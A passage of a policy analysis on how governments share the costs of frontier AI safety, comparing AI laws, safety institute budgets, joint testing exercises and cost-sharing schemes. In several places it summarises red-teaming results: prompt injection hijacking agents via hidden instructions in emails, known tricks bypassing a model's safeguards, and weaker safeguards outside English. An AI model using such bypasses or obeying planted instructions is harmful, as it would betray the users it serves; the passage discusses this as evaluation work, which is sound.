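Taiwan passed an AI law in December 2025 that sets out principles but no penalties. It instructs the digital ministry to develop a way of classifying risks with reference to international standards. Taiwan is borrowing ideas from abroad, as in a de jure Brussels effect, but companies face few new duties until other laws make the principles specific.

Vietnam also passed an AI law that December, and it took effect in March 2026. The law sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU does, and imposes binding duties on companies. Vietnam's officials could study Asian as well as European examples. Pháp luật và Phát triển, a Vietnamese legal portal, has a chapter-by-chapter summary of Korea's Act. Vietnam is much poorer than Japan or Singapore, so lack of money does not explain why those two have no similar duties.

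India shows that a huge population does not necessarily lead to binding rules. Its government told parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law on AI. In March 2024 it asked companies to get permission before releasing insufficiently tested models, but start-ups objected and it dropped the request within two weeks. Guidelines from November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws. Indian companies' objections explain the 2024 reversal better than reliance on EU protection does, since the AI Act was no less certain when India made the request than when it withdrew it.

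### Comparing the six governments

If effort rises with population, as in the worked model with two governments, the largest Asian countries should be the most active.

| Government | Spillover at which it would stop | Main approach in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India | Would never stop | Guidelines and existing laws |
| Japan | 27% | Promotion law without penalties |
| Vietnam | 22% | Binding law based on risk |
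| South Korea | 11% | Binding law, including duties for the largest models |
| Taiwan | 5% | Law setting out principles |
| Singapore | 1% | Voluntary frameworks and testing tools |

The prediction fails badly for India. India has more than three times the EU's population, so it would value protection at about 32 units to the EU's 10. If all protection crossed borders, India would provide all of it and the EU would free-ride. Population is a poor measure of how much a government cares about frontier risks or can afford to spend on them. Economic size does not give the right order either, since Japan's economy is more than twice as large as Korea's.

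These governments' rules also don't consistently fit the free-riding pattern. South Korea imposes duties that address dangers in the model itself, which a free rider would not do because EU rules probably protect outsiders best against those dangers. Singapore fits the pattern better, since its election law and its tools for testing finished products address dangers in how AI is used. Japan has no binding AI-specific rules for either kind of danger, though its general laws still apply.

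The comparison rules out a strong version of the free-riding argument, in which expected EU protection is enough to stop a government from acting. Each government may still have done slightly less than it would have done alone. Without the AI Act, Japan might have kept the lawmakers' proposed duties and Korea might have set higher fines, but a comparison of six different countries cannot settle whether they would have.

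Other governments are moving in Korea's direction. In November 2026 ZDNet Korea reported that Australia was preparing a law to require risk assessments and incident reports for frontier AI. By then the European Commission had been able to enforce the EU's duties for three months, so a government that was free-riding on them should have felt the least need for its own law.

### Whether domestic developers explain the pattern better

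A government with domestic AI companies has a reason to keep rules light. Korea has several developers of large language models, including Naver and LG, and its government subsidises them. One of the task forces announced in November 2026 will test at least ten combinations of Korean models and Korean AI chips. Japan also supports domestic models, and SoftBank, one of its largest technology investors, owns a substantial stake in OpenAI.

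Korea's interest in growing its own AI industry explains the details of its law well. Korean developers have trained their models with far less compute than the largest American ones, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP puts the safety duties on foreign companies and probably spares every domestic one. The EU's lower threshold would have come much closer to covering Korean models. The ministry said it had considered the growth of the domestic industry and kept requirements to the necessary minimum. The law's low fines and long grace period also suit a government that hopes its own companies will soon reach the frontier.

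Korea has duties for the largest models and Japan has none, although both countries have domestic AI developers. Local politics probably explains more of that difference. Korean lawmakers introduced 477 bills mentioning AI between mid-2024 and October 2026, nearly five times the monthly rate of the previous parliament. The public was alarmed by deepfakes and both main parties favoured a framework law, so the government had more reason to accept some binding rules.

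Singapore is a problem for this explanation too. It has no large developer to protect and could copy Korea's duties without burdening a local company, yet it relies on voluntary measures. It wants foreign AI companies to open offices and hire engineers there. A government can compete for AI investment without a national champion, and the desire for that investment probably explains more about Singapore's approach than its small AI industry or the protection it expects from the EU.

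## Who pays for testing frontier models and who uses the results

A government that seems to free-ride on others' rules may still contribute by testing models. Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea fund public bodies that do this, while Switzerland has none. The EU has the strictest law but only a few dozen people to check what developers tell it.

Testing also affects people abroad in different ways than law does. Anyone can download a test that British officials have published, but the officials don't have to reveal what they learned from a model that is still secret.

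### What a testing programme produces

To test whether a model could help with a cyberattack, for example, evaluators write a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and give the model the software it would need. They run it many times and count how often it succeeds. Then they try to get past its safeguards, because refusals offer no protection if a well-known trick can bypass them.

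A government that pays for this work gets four things, which differ in how easily other countries can use them.

| What the government pays for | Can it keep this from others? | What happens when several governments do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods and software | No | Mostly the best version counts |
| Results on a particular model | Yes, unless it publishes them | The best test counts when measuring a danger, but efforts add up when looking for flaws |
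| Skilled staff and early access | Yes | Neither, since one government's staff and access are of no use to the next |
| Tests for local languages and infrastructure | No, once published, but few outsiders need them | Neither, since each country's work counts mainly at home |

Methods spread most easily. The main British example is Inspect, free software for running and scoring tests, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) released in 2024. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes already use it, as do independent evaluators in the United States and elsewhere. In June 2026, AISI began releasing more of the software behind its own tests.

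Published test questions become less useful over time, though. Developers may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and its score then shows only that it has seen the answers. Institutes therefore have a reason to keep their best questions secret, so outsiders get the tools for running a test more often than the questions.

Switzerland contributes testing methods even though it has no testing institute. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich helped publish AgentDojo, a set of tests. It measures whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The American institute built on AgentDojo and reported in January 2025 that new attacks had raised the success rate against one agent from 11% to 81%. Swiss taxpayers paid for part of this work through federal funding of ETH Zurich, though the government did not plan it as a contribution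 to frontier safety.

Many weak tests of how dangerous a particular model is don't add up to a strong one. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's finding that tests can underestimate what a model can do when evaluators let it use less computing power, and AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". In a hypothetical case where a model can break into a network only after €10,000 of computing, ten governments that each stop at €1,000 will all conclude that it can't. If a minister took their ten reassuring reports as independent confirmation, that would be worse than having no reports.

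Looking for flaws is different because each team uses its own methods and may find flaws the others missed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Fixing a vulnerability in the model itself helps users in every country, even if nobody publishes the finding.

A published test result can be useful on its own. The AI Security Institute compared closed models with leading models whose weights anyone can download. It found that two of the downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same hacking ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A Swiss official can use this to estimate a deadline for fixing vulnerable software. If a closed model can find a certain kind of weakness in hospital software today, attackers may have a free model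 that can do the same in about half a year.

Staff and early access are the hardest parts to share. A developer that lets British officials use an unreleased model does not automatically give other governments access. Each additional government with early access is another place from which secrets could leak, so developers have some reason to keep the number small.

### Budgets, staff and powers

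Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest institute for which there are good figures. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, and it has priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. DSIT, the science and technology department that runs it, says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October. That is about $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the government spread it over four years, the institute's annual budget would rise by nearly half.

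The American body is much smaller, although most of the leading developers are American. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives its allocation as $10 million a year. CAISSI has had no permanent director for months, and in August Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely models performed.

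Others in Washington want the centre to grow. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) says the $10 million came from $55 million for AI work at the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and asks Congress to fund that work fully. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put the centre's current budget slightly higher, at $11 million, and set out a request for $28 million in the next financial year. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

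Even with $28 million, the centre might share little of what it finds with other countries. According to Gates and Szakal, the extra money is meant to speed up adoption of American AI and secure American dominance, as well as to pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats and of Chinese models. The administration had also not released a voluntary testing framework that officials finalised in August, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. But in October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that it produced with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

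The EU has a small evaluation unit and buys much of its testing from outside. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help over three years, on top of what it spends on salaries. The work covers dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A few member states have their own bodies, such as France's INESIA, which coordinates existing agencies and laboratories.

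In 2024, Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute. Japan's institute opened in February 2024 and had about 30 staff at the end of 2025, when the government announced plans to double that number and later move towards British staffing levels. South Korea's opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics laboratory, with plans for about 30 staff. Singapore's is part of the Digital Trust Centre, which the government founded at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 with S$50 million. That money also covers other work, such as privacy technology, so the figures below probably overstate what Singapore spends on testing models.

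| Where | Annual budget | Per resident | Per million of GDP | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million (2026) | $1.28 | £22 | Over 100 technical (2026) |
| United States | $10 million (2026) | $0.03 | $0.33 | – |
| European Union | – | – | – | 36 in the evaluation unit (2026) |
| Canada | C$10 million (2024 plan) | $0.18 | C$3 | – |
| Japan | – | – | – | About 30 (2025) |
| South Korea | – | – | – | About 30 (2024 plan) |
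| Singapore | S$10 million (2022 grant over five years) | $1.26 | S$13 | – |
| Switzerland | No institute | $0 | CHF 0 | None |

Dashes mark missing figures. The GDP column shows each budget relative to GDP in the same currency, so exchange rates don't affect it.

Only the EU's evaluators can use a legal power to make a developer hand over a model, because they are part of the Commission. The other bodies depend on agreements or on publicly available models. This includes South Korea's institute, because the power to demand data belongs to the ministry.

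### Whether smaller economies give less

The table does not show larger economies spending larger shares of their income on testing, as they would if testing were like deterrence in NATO. Britain spends roughly 65 times as large a share of its GDP on testing as the United States does, and Canada about nine times as large a share. Among the four governments with budgets, the rank correlation between economic size and share spent is −0.4, whereas Olson and Zeckhauser found 0.490 for NATO in 1964.

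The correlation of −0.4 means very little on its own. Four or five countries are too few to show a pattern, and two of the budgets are several years old. Adding Switzerland with a budget of zero would change the correlation to exactly 0.

Staff numbers show the same pattern, though they aren't strictly comparable. Britain has about 1.4 technical staff per million residents, compared with 0.6 in South Korea under its original plan, 0.2 in Japan and 0.08 in the EU's evaluation unit. The EU figure leaves out national bodies and hired experts, but they would have to increase it many times over to match Britain's.

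A testing team has a minimum useful size, which partly explains why small countries that test at all spend a lot per head. A laboratory with a $10 million budget costs about $1.64 per Singaporean and 3 cents per American, and that budget pays for the same tests in either country. Other small countries spend nothing. Free-riding would then show up as small countries having no institute, rather than as low spending by those that have one.

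The American figure of $10 million is also misleadingly low, because it excludes spending by the country's security agencies and nuclear weapons laboratories, which can test models in secret. The developers are based in the United States too, and they test their own products at their own expense. But ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one developer doesn't think its own tests make public ones unnecessary.

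The United States does not seem to be free-riding on Britain, even though Americans benefit when British evaluators find a flaw in an American model. A free rider would have let the British do the work, but the White House interrupted it in September.

### The international network's joint tests

Ten governments founded an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Switzerland was not among the founders. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it. Its three joint exercises show fairly well which parts of testing governments are willing to share.

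In the first joint test, in late 2024, British, American and Singaporean experts examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download. They tested its general knowledge, its ability in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a given text. They mainly wanted to learn how institutes could run a test the same way, since small differences in setup can change a score.

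Singapore led the second exercise, on safeguards in different languages. Participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain tested two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, which were requests for help with violent and other crimes, attempts to obtain private information or copyrighted text, or tricks to get around a refusal.

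Safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The participants also used an AI model to judge the answers, and human reviewers did not always agree with its verdicts. A government that relied on an English-language test with an automatic judge could therefore be wrong about how often the safeguards fail for its own citizens and how often the judge detects those failures.

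This exercise is the strongest argument for small institutes. Britain could hire Kiswahili speakers, but Kenyan evaluators are more likely to know how a fraudster in Nairobi would phrase a request. Each team supplied something the others lacked, and together they learned more about testing models in different languages than any one team would have alone. Most of the direct benefit of testing in a particular language still goes to its speakers, so a government that leaves its language out can't count on anyone else to test in it.

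The third exercise, in 2025, dealt with AI agents and had the same nine participants as before. Singapore led the part on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. The participants used tasks from published tests on both open and closed models. Again they focused more on how to test the models than on ranking them, because the field was so new.

The United States helped to lead the first exercise but does not appear among the participants in the other two. More importantly, none of the three gave the whole network access to a leading model before release. Governments shared methods, translations and results on models that were already public, which are useful but are also the parts of testing that a government loses least by sharing.

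Britain and the United States have cooperated more closely with each other. In 2024 their AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published a report. The American evaluators found that publicly known tricks bypassed the model's built-in safeguards in most of the cases they tried. Other governments could read the report, but only after the two institutes had finished, and they had no say in what the institutes tested.

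### How other countries use British testing

Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute, began before there was much EU protection to rely on. The government announced £100 million for its forerunner in April 2023, two months before the European Parliament added general-purpose AI to its version of the AI Act. The institute's *Fourth progress report* recorded more than 30 researchers in the technical team by May 2024. The team more than tripled over the period in which the Act came into force, whereas crowding out would be expected to shrink it.

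Britain is a medium-sized country paying for work that benefits everyone else, but it also gains a good deal itself. Its security services learn what the newest models can do months before attackers have them. An industry has also grown up around testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the wider business of checking AI products with 12,500 British jobs and more than £1 billion a year. They suggest that British firms would have an advantage if Inspect became the standard, because British workers already know it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain could become a global leader in exporting such services. Similar private national benefits kept some small NATO allies spending on defence.

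The EU is well placed to benefit from British testing. Evaluators hired by the AI Office can use British software for free, and Europeans get any fixes that developers make to their models after British tests. But the EU contributes in return through binding rules that probably make models somewhat safer for the British, so it doesn't meet the fourth condition for free-riding. There is also no sign that the Commission kept its evaluation unit small because AISI exists, since ordinary budget limits are enough to explain the unit's size.

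Britain and the EU have what could be called a division of labour, in which Britain tests and the EU regulates, but neither side has agreed to it and they don't share information as partners would. AISI's most valuable findings concern unreleased models that developers showed it voluntarily, and those developers would be less open if they expected every finding to reach a regulator that can fine them. The EU's confidential reports don't automatically reach London either. If AISI found a serious flaw that a developer declined to fix, the EU could act on it, but only if somebody told the AI Office.

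British testing seems to have encouraged other governments to do their own testing more than it has led them to rely on Britain's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, often set up with British help. In 2024 AISI announced a partnership with Canada's institute, and in May 2026 it agreed to share research findings with Australia's. Japan's wish to reach British staffing levels is particularly clear evidence, since a government that relied on AISI would have little reason to match its size. Britain's example probably makes a new institute easier to justify to a finance ministry, and AISI's free software makes one cheaper to start.

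On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham went further and said he was opening up the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The institute is also due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Standards and software cost Britain almost nothing extra when another country uses them, but engineers' time is limited. If ten governments each asked for the full-time help of three engineers, they would take up 30 members of a technical team of 100.

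Anyone who relies on British testing also relies on American permission. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunt reason for the White House wanting American agencies to review new models first: "Because they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters story, gives a more diplomatic reason, which is that Washington first wanted to make sure American systems were secure. The interruption to British testing lasted 17 days.

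Developers sometimes give testers only a week or two with a model before launch, so a model released in those 17 days could have reached the public without any British examination. A Canadian official who assumed that AISI had seen it would have been wrong. A second institute is a useful backup against illness, error or budget cuts in the first, but not against a decision in Washington if it depends on the same voluntary access. The EU's legal right to demand a model is more independent, although it would also be hard to enforce against an American order.

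British evaluators also acknowledge limits to what their work can establish. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Even a government that relies on the best testing body in the world would be using tests that can show a model is dangerous much more easily than they can show it is safe.

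### Using results without evaluators of one's own

If AISI published a finding that a new model completed 20% of a set of hacking tasks, what could a government with no evaluators do with it?

A reader could not tell from the figure alone whether 20% is alarming. That depends on how hard the tasks were, how much computing power the model could use and whether the evaluators switched off its safeguards. If they allowed too little computing power, the true figure might be far higher. An experienced evaluator would look for these details first, but a civil servant without training might not know that they matter.

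A country that relied on British tests also couldn't tell whether the results apply at home. A Swiss canton might want to know if the same model could break into the software that runs its water supply, which the British have never seen. A hospital in Quebec might want to know if the model's safeguards work in Canadian French. Someone has to write those tests, and nobody in London has a reason to. Results also go out of date. When a developer updates a model or lets it use new tools, a country that can't repeat a test has to guess whether the old result still holds.

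Another government will not send confidential details of a dangerous flaw to an office that has nobody cleared to read them and nowhere secure to store them. The country without experts would probably receive only a summary, if anything, and could ask few useful questions about it.

The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal made a similar point about companies in 1989 and 1990. They argued that a firm's own research also gives it the ability to understand and use what others have discovered, which they called "absorptive capacity". Others' discoveries can therefore give a firm a reason to do more research as well as a reason to do less.

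The worked model with two governments can show how much this might matter. In this example, the small neighbour has *b* = 2, the bloc supplies 10 units and the spillover is 0.5, so 5 units could reach the neighbour. Suppose half of this arrives automatically through repaired models, and the other half is test results that are useless without a local team, which costs 0.2 units, or €2 million a year.

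The team raises the protection of the neighbour's people from 2.5 units to 5.2, counting the team's own effort, and leaves the country about €13 million a year better off after paying for it. The team would be worth having at any cost up to about €21 million. (As before, the numbers are invented.) In the original model, this neighbour spent nothing because everything it received from abroad was a substitute for its own work. Here its best choice is to hire only the small team.

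A government that did this would still leave most of the testing to others, and it might still be free-riding if it shared nothing. But having no evaluators at all is hard to defend even from a selfish point of view. For Switzerland, €2 million is about 20 cents per resident. Its federal technology institutes already train people who could do the work, so a shortage of talent is unlikely to be the obstacle.

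## When relying on another government is reasonable and how costs can be shared

A country that keeps a few evaluators and relies on other governments for the rest of the work saves money, but other countries may not lose much. They lose only if the work it leaves undone would have added to what the EU, Britain and the United States already do.

### The case for leaving the work to others

In the worked model of a large bloc and one small neighbour, where all protection crossed the border, complete free-riding cost the two governments together about €1.9 million a year. That figure assumes that every euro the neighbour might have spent would have bought new protection. If the neighbour spent the missing €20 million but a tenth of its work repeated tests the bloc had already run, the two governments together would be slightly worse off than under free-riding. If half the work were repetition,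 they would lose about €8.6 million. With ten such neighbours, far more protection is missing, so their work would just about pay for itself even if half of it were repetition.

Countries duplicate one another's laws more easily than one another's tests. If 20 countries copied the EU's duties for frontier models, and each copy cost a developer €3 million a year in staff and paperwork, the developer would pay €60 million a year. (These figures are also invented.) OpenAI could afford that, but a smaller developer such as Cohere might struggle. Rules that differ are worse than copies. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warn in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that developers may be unwilling to export to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable.

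Small regulators also add little pressure. A developer that refuses to fix a model for the whole EU market is unlikely to fix it for Switzerland.

Governments can also learn from one another's differences. Britain tests models by agreement and the EU requires reports by law, so comparing them might show whether developers are more candid with a partner than with a regulator. This is a reason for a country to try a different approach, but it doesn't justify having neither a law nor evaluators.

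These arguments are strongest against passing a law that many other jurisdictions already have. They are much weaker against collecting incident reports or searching for flaws, because each government's work adds to what the others have found.

Total frontier testing is probably far below the level at which more would be wasted. The EU's evaluation unit is small. In the letter that Andy Burnham read to MPs, which Byrne reproduces, the AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it called this highly uncertain. Free-riding need not be the reason for this shortfall. The US government also spends little on its public testing body, and trust in the EU to do the job is very unlikely to be the reason.

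### What the relying country cannot control

The EU wrote its rules for people in the EU. If the AI Office has only one team available and must choose between fixing weak safeguards in German and in Japanese, it will presumably choose German. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a few governments already make many safety decisions because some countries build frontier AI while others mostly use it.

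The EU may also relax its regulation of AI. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Legislators later postponed the high-risk duties but kept those for frontier models. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. If the Commission agreed to enforce the Act less strictly against OpenAI in return for lower tariffs on European cars, Switzerland would lose protection and get nothing in return.

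If the EU repealed its frontier AI duties, a country that had relied on them could not replace the lost protection quickly. South Korea took more than four years to get from its first AI bill to a law. A government could shorten the delay by passing a standby law that ministers could activate after a repeal. The law would impose little burden while the EU's rules lasted, but it would work only if officials noticed that the EU was weakening its protection, and a regulator can enforce less without announcing it, by opening fewer investigations.

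People outside the EU also cannot hold it to account. A Swiss voter cannot vote out a member of the European Parliament, and the EU never promised to protect her. If her own government had relied on the EU without saying so, she might find after an accident that nobody had been responsible for preventing it.

### How medicines regulators rely on one another

Medicines regulators have dealt with many of these problems by relying on one another openly. Since January 2024, companies have been able to ask Britain's regulator, the MHRA, for a shortened review of a medicine already approved in the EU, the United States, Switzerland, Australia, Canada, Japan or Singapore. The company submits the foreign regulator's full assessment report. The MHRA aims to decide within 60 days in simple cases and 110 days in others, and it can still refuse.

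Swiss law requires Swissmedic, the country's medicines regulator, to take foreign test results into account when a country with comparable controls has already approved a medicine. Swissmedic can then concentrate on whatever raises doubts, though it usually examines completely new substances more fully.

Both agencies keep scientists who can judge a clinical trial, inspectors who visit factories, and systems for collecting reports of side effects. They also do some of the work for other regulators. Britain, Switzerland, Australia, Canada and Singapore belong to the Access Consortium, whose regulators can divide up an application. One may assess the manufacturing data, another the animal studies and a third the clinical trials, and each country then makes its own decision. A member that does its share of the assessments is not free-riding.

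A second full review seldom leads to a different decision. Kashoki and colleagues (2020) compared American and European decisions on 107 applications for new medicines and found that the two regulators agreed on whether to approve in more than 90% of cases.

Reliance saves less time than the 60-day target suggests, because the short review can begin only after another regulator has finished. Companies also tend to apply in small markets later. Zeukeng and colleagues (2018) looked at 134 new drugs that the American, European and Swiss regulators all approved between 2007 and 2016, and found that Swissmedic approved only a handful of them first.

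The evidence on safety is less direct, since little research compares patients in countries that rely on foreign reviews with patients elsewhere. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 medicines that the American regulator approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a safety event, such as a withdrawal or a new serious warning. A country that had relied on those approvals would have needed side-effect reports, its own or another country's, to catch the same problems.

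Thalidomide, a sedative that harmed more than 10,000 babies around 1960, is the classic case for a second opinion. It was already on sale in dozens of countries when Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American regulator, refused to approve it without better safety data. Reviews are much stricter now, but regulators still disagree. In August 2024 Britain's MHRA approved the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, a month after the EU's expert committee had recommended refusing it. Britain would have had no basis for disagreeing without its own experts. The EU committee changed its mind that November.

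### Where frontier models differ

The AI Office does not approve models before they go on sale, so a Swiss official has no decision to adopt. If the office receives a developer's report and does nothing, the official cannot tell whether it is satisfied or has not read the report yet.

Medicines regulators also have common standards. Those in Europe, Japan and the United States began agreeing in 1990 on what companies must show and how to present it. AI evaluators have no comparable agreement yet. Developers may also update a model several times within a year, whereas a pill's ingredients stay the same.

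Refusing approval at home also protects people less from AI models than from drugs. If Swissmedic rejects a dangerous drug, few Swiss patients will take it, but if Switzerland bans a model that helps with hacking, criminals in other countries can still use it against Swiss hospitals.

Drug companies pay fees to have their products reviewed, and these fees provide most of the European Medicines Agency's income. By contrast, taxpayers fund most public testing of frontier models, so governments can save money by leaving it to others.

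Relying on the EU is therefore easiest to defend when the danger is one that a developer must fix in the model itself, such as help with designing a pathogen, and when the relying government can see the EU's work, understand it and notice if it stops. No government outside the EU can clearly do all three today, mainly because the important documents are confidential.

### Formal reliance and mutual recognition

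A small country could obtain those documents without writing its own safety rules. Switzerland, for instance, could require any developer that sells a frontier model there to send the Swiss government a copy of the report it submits to the AI Office. Sending the copy would cost the developer almost nothing, though each new recipient would increase the risk of leaks. The AI Act also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement.

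This would give a minister who must sign a decision a reason to employ people who can read the evidence behind it. But it would give the minister no reason to pay for the EU's work, and may make it more comfortable to contribute nothing. The EU could address this by sharing confidential reports only with governments that have secure offices and trained staff, and that send back what they find.

Mutual recognition goes further, because each side agrees to accept the other's checks. The EU and the United States do this for inspections of medicine factories. Each side has a reason to keep its inspectors competent, since the other can withdraw recognition. But companies may choose the most lenient checker. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years under a German body's certificate, which was valid throughout the EU.

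For frontier AI, governments would most naturally recognise each other's test results. The AI Office might accept AISI's test of whether a model can help with biological weapons as part of a developer's evidence, so the developer would not have to arrange the same test twice. Both Britain and the EU could gain. This arrangement would not help a country like Switzerland, which has no testing institute and so has little to exchange.

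### Paying for tests together

A country without an institute can still contribute money. Ho and colleagues propose an "AI Safety Project" that would bring together researchers from many countries and give them computing power and access to advanced models. They cite CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as one precedent. Its members pay in proportion to national income.

If the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Switzerland and Singapore funded a €100 million testing programme in proportion to GDP, the EU would pay about €60 million, Britain €11 million and Switzerland €3 million. These are small sums for governments. But Britain already spends about seven times its share on AISI and might cut AISI's budget by whatever it contributed, in which case total spending would rise by less than €100 million. Ho and colleagues also worry that developers might not give such a project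 enough access, and that it might draw safety researchers away from companies where they could do more good.

Developers could pay part of the cost of testing through a levy, as drug companies do for drug reviews. Governments would then have much less reason to free-ride, because staying out would save them little. But the testers would depend on money from the companies they test, so governments would have to set the levy in law and not let developers choose their tester.

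Matching contributions would change incentives more directly. In the worked model with full spillover, the bloc already spends €100 million. Another €10 million of testing would be worth only about €2 million to the small neighbour, so the neighbour pays nothing. If the bloc offered to add €5 for every €1 the neighbour put into extra tests, the same €10 million of testing would cost the neighbour about €1.7 million, which is less than it would gain. The neighbour would keep contributing until the budget reached €120 million, which is also the best total for the two together. With ten neighbours, each puts in €1 for every €5 from the bloc, and all eleven governments want a budget of €300 million.

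| | One neighbour | Ten neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Budget without matching | €100 million | €100 million |
| Budget with matching | €120 million | €300 million |
| Extra payment by the bloc | €16.7 million | €66.7 million |
| Payment by each neighbour | €3.3 million | €13.3 million |
| Net gain to the bloc | €1.6 million | €43 million |
| Net gain to each neighbour | €0.3 million | €8.6 million |

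The gains might not cover the cost of negotiating with one neighbour, but with ten they are substantial, and so is the temptation to cheat. If one neighbour pulled out, the other ten governments would still want a budget of €280 million, so the one that left would get nearly as much protection without paying and be about €12 million a year better off than if it had stayed.

The offer would also have to cover only extra spending, because the EU gains nothing by paying for tests that its neighbours would have run anyway. Applied strictly, this rule would unfairly favour Switzerland, which has no large programme, over Britain, which already runs one. A government that expected such an offer might also delay its own programme to qualify. Counting spending from the past few years as part of each country's contribution would reduce both problems.

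### Clubs with benefits for members

The economist William Nordhaus studied the same temptation to free-ride in climate policy. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he modelled groups of countries that agree to cut emissions and found that ambitious groups broke up if members could leave without penalty. In his model, a fairly small tariff on imports from non-members was enough to keep many countries in.

An AI safety club could hold together without tariffs by reserving some benefits for members, such as confidential test results, help from the club's evaluators and a say in which models they test next. In the example with ten neighbours, membership would have to be worth about €12 million more a year to each country to remove its incentive to leave. Early warning of how new models could harm its hospitals and power stations might be worth that much to a country with no evaluators of its own.

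The club should share some information with countries outside it. If its members learned that a model could break into a widely used kind of water pump, withholding the warning from Kenya would punish Kenyans for their government's decision. It might also hurt the members, since attackers could use an unprotected network in Nairobi to reach one in Berlin.

Rival clubs are another danger. Chan and Alden warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and by China could split standards and disrupt the industry's supply chains. A club without China would have little influence over models Chinese developers publish for anyone to download. A club without the United States would lack the home government of most leading developers, though it could still regulate what they sell in its members' markets.

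### The Council of Europe convention

A treaty could combine all these remedies. The most encouraging precedent is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. It restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that didn't join, and its members later created a fund that pays poorer members' extra costs of complying. Together, these measures gave potential free-riders a reason to join.

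The Council of Europe's AI convention has neither feature. It opened for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include the EU, Britain, Switzerland, Canada, Japan and the United States. It requires them to have a way of assessing AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether some uses need a ban. Each party reports to a conference of all the parties, which cannot impose fines.

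The convention does not require governments to test frontier models or pay for tests, so it hardly changes the incentive to free-ride on frontier AI safety. It may still help by getting governments used to reporting to one another.

### Proposals for 2027

Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their November summit. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would have four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must be used for good purposes and kept out of the wrong hands. Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories.

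The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a firmer arrangement and, alongside its November report, asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security during its presidency. Ministers have not adopted that aim. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament on 27 November that the government would give full details of its priorities after the G20's Miami summit.

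None of the four guardrails covers who pays. Britain has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and its latest Budget added £500 million for several purposes, including testing frontier AI. This generosity gives other governments less reason to build or fund anything. Britain could have offered AISI's help on better terms to countries that contribute staff or money.

Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), though he accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards before the summit. If every government waits for an agreement before it legislates, a single reluctant power can delay them all. Britain could avoid this by passing a law that takes effect once a few named countries have similar ones.

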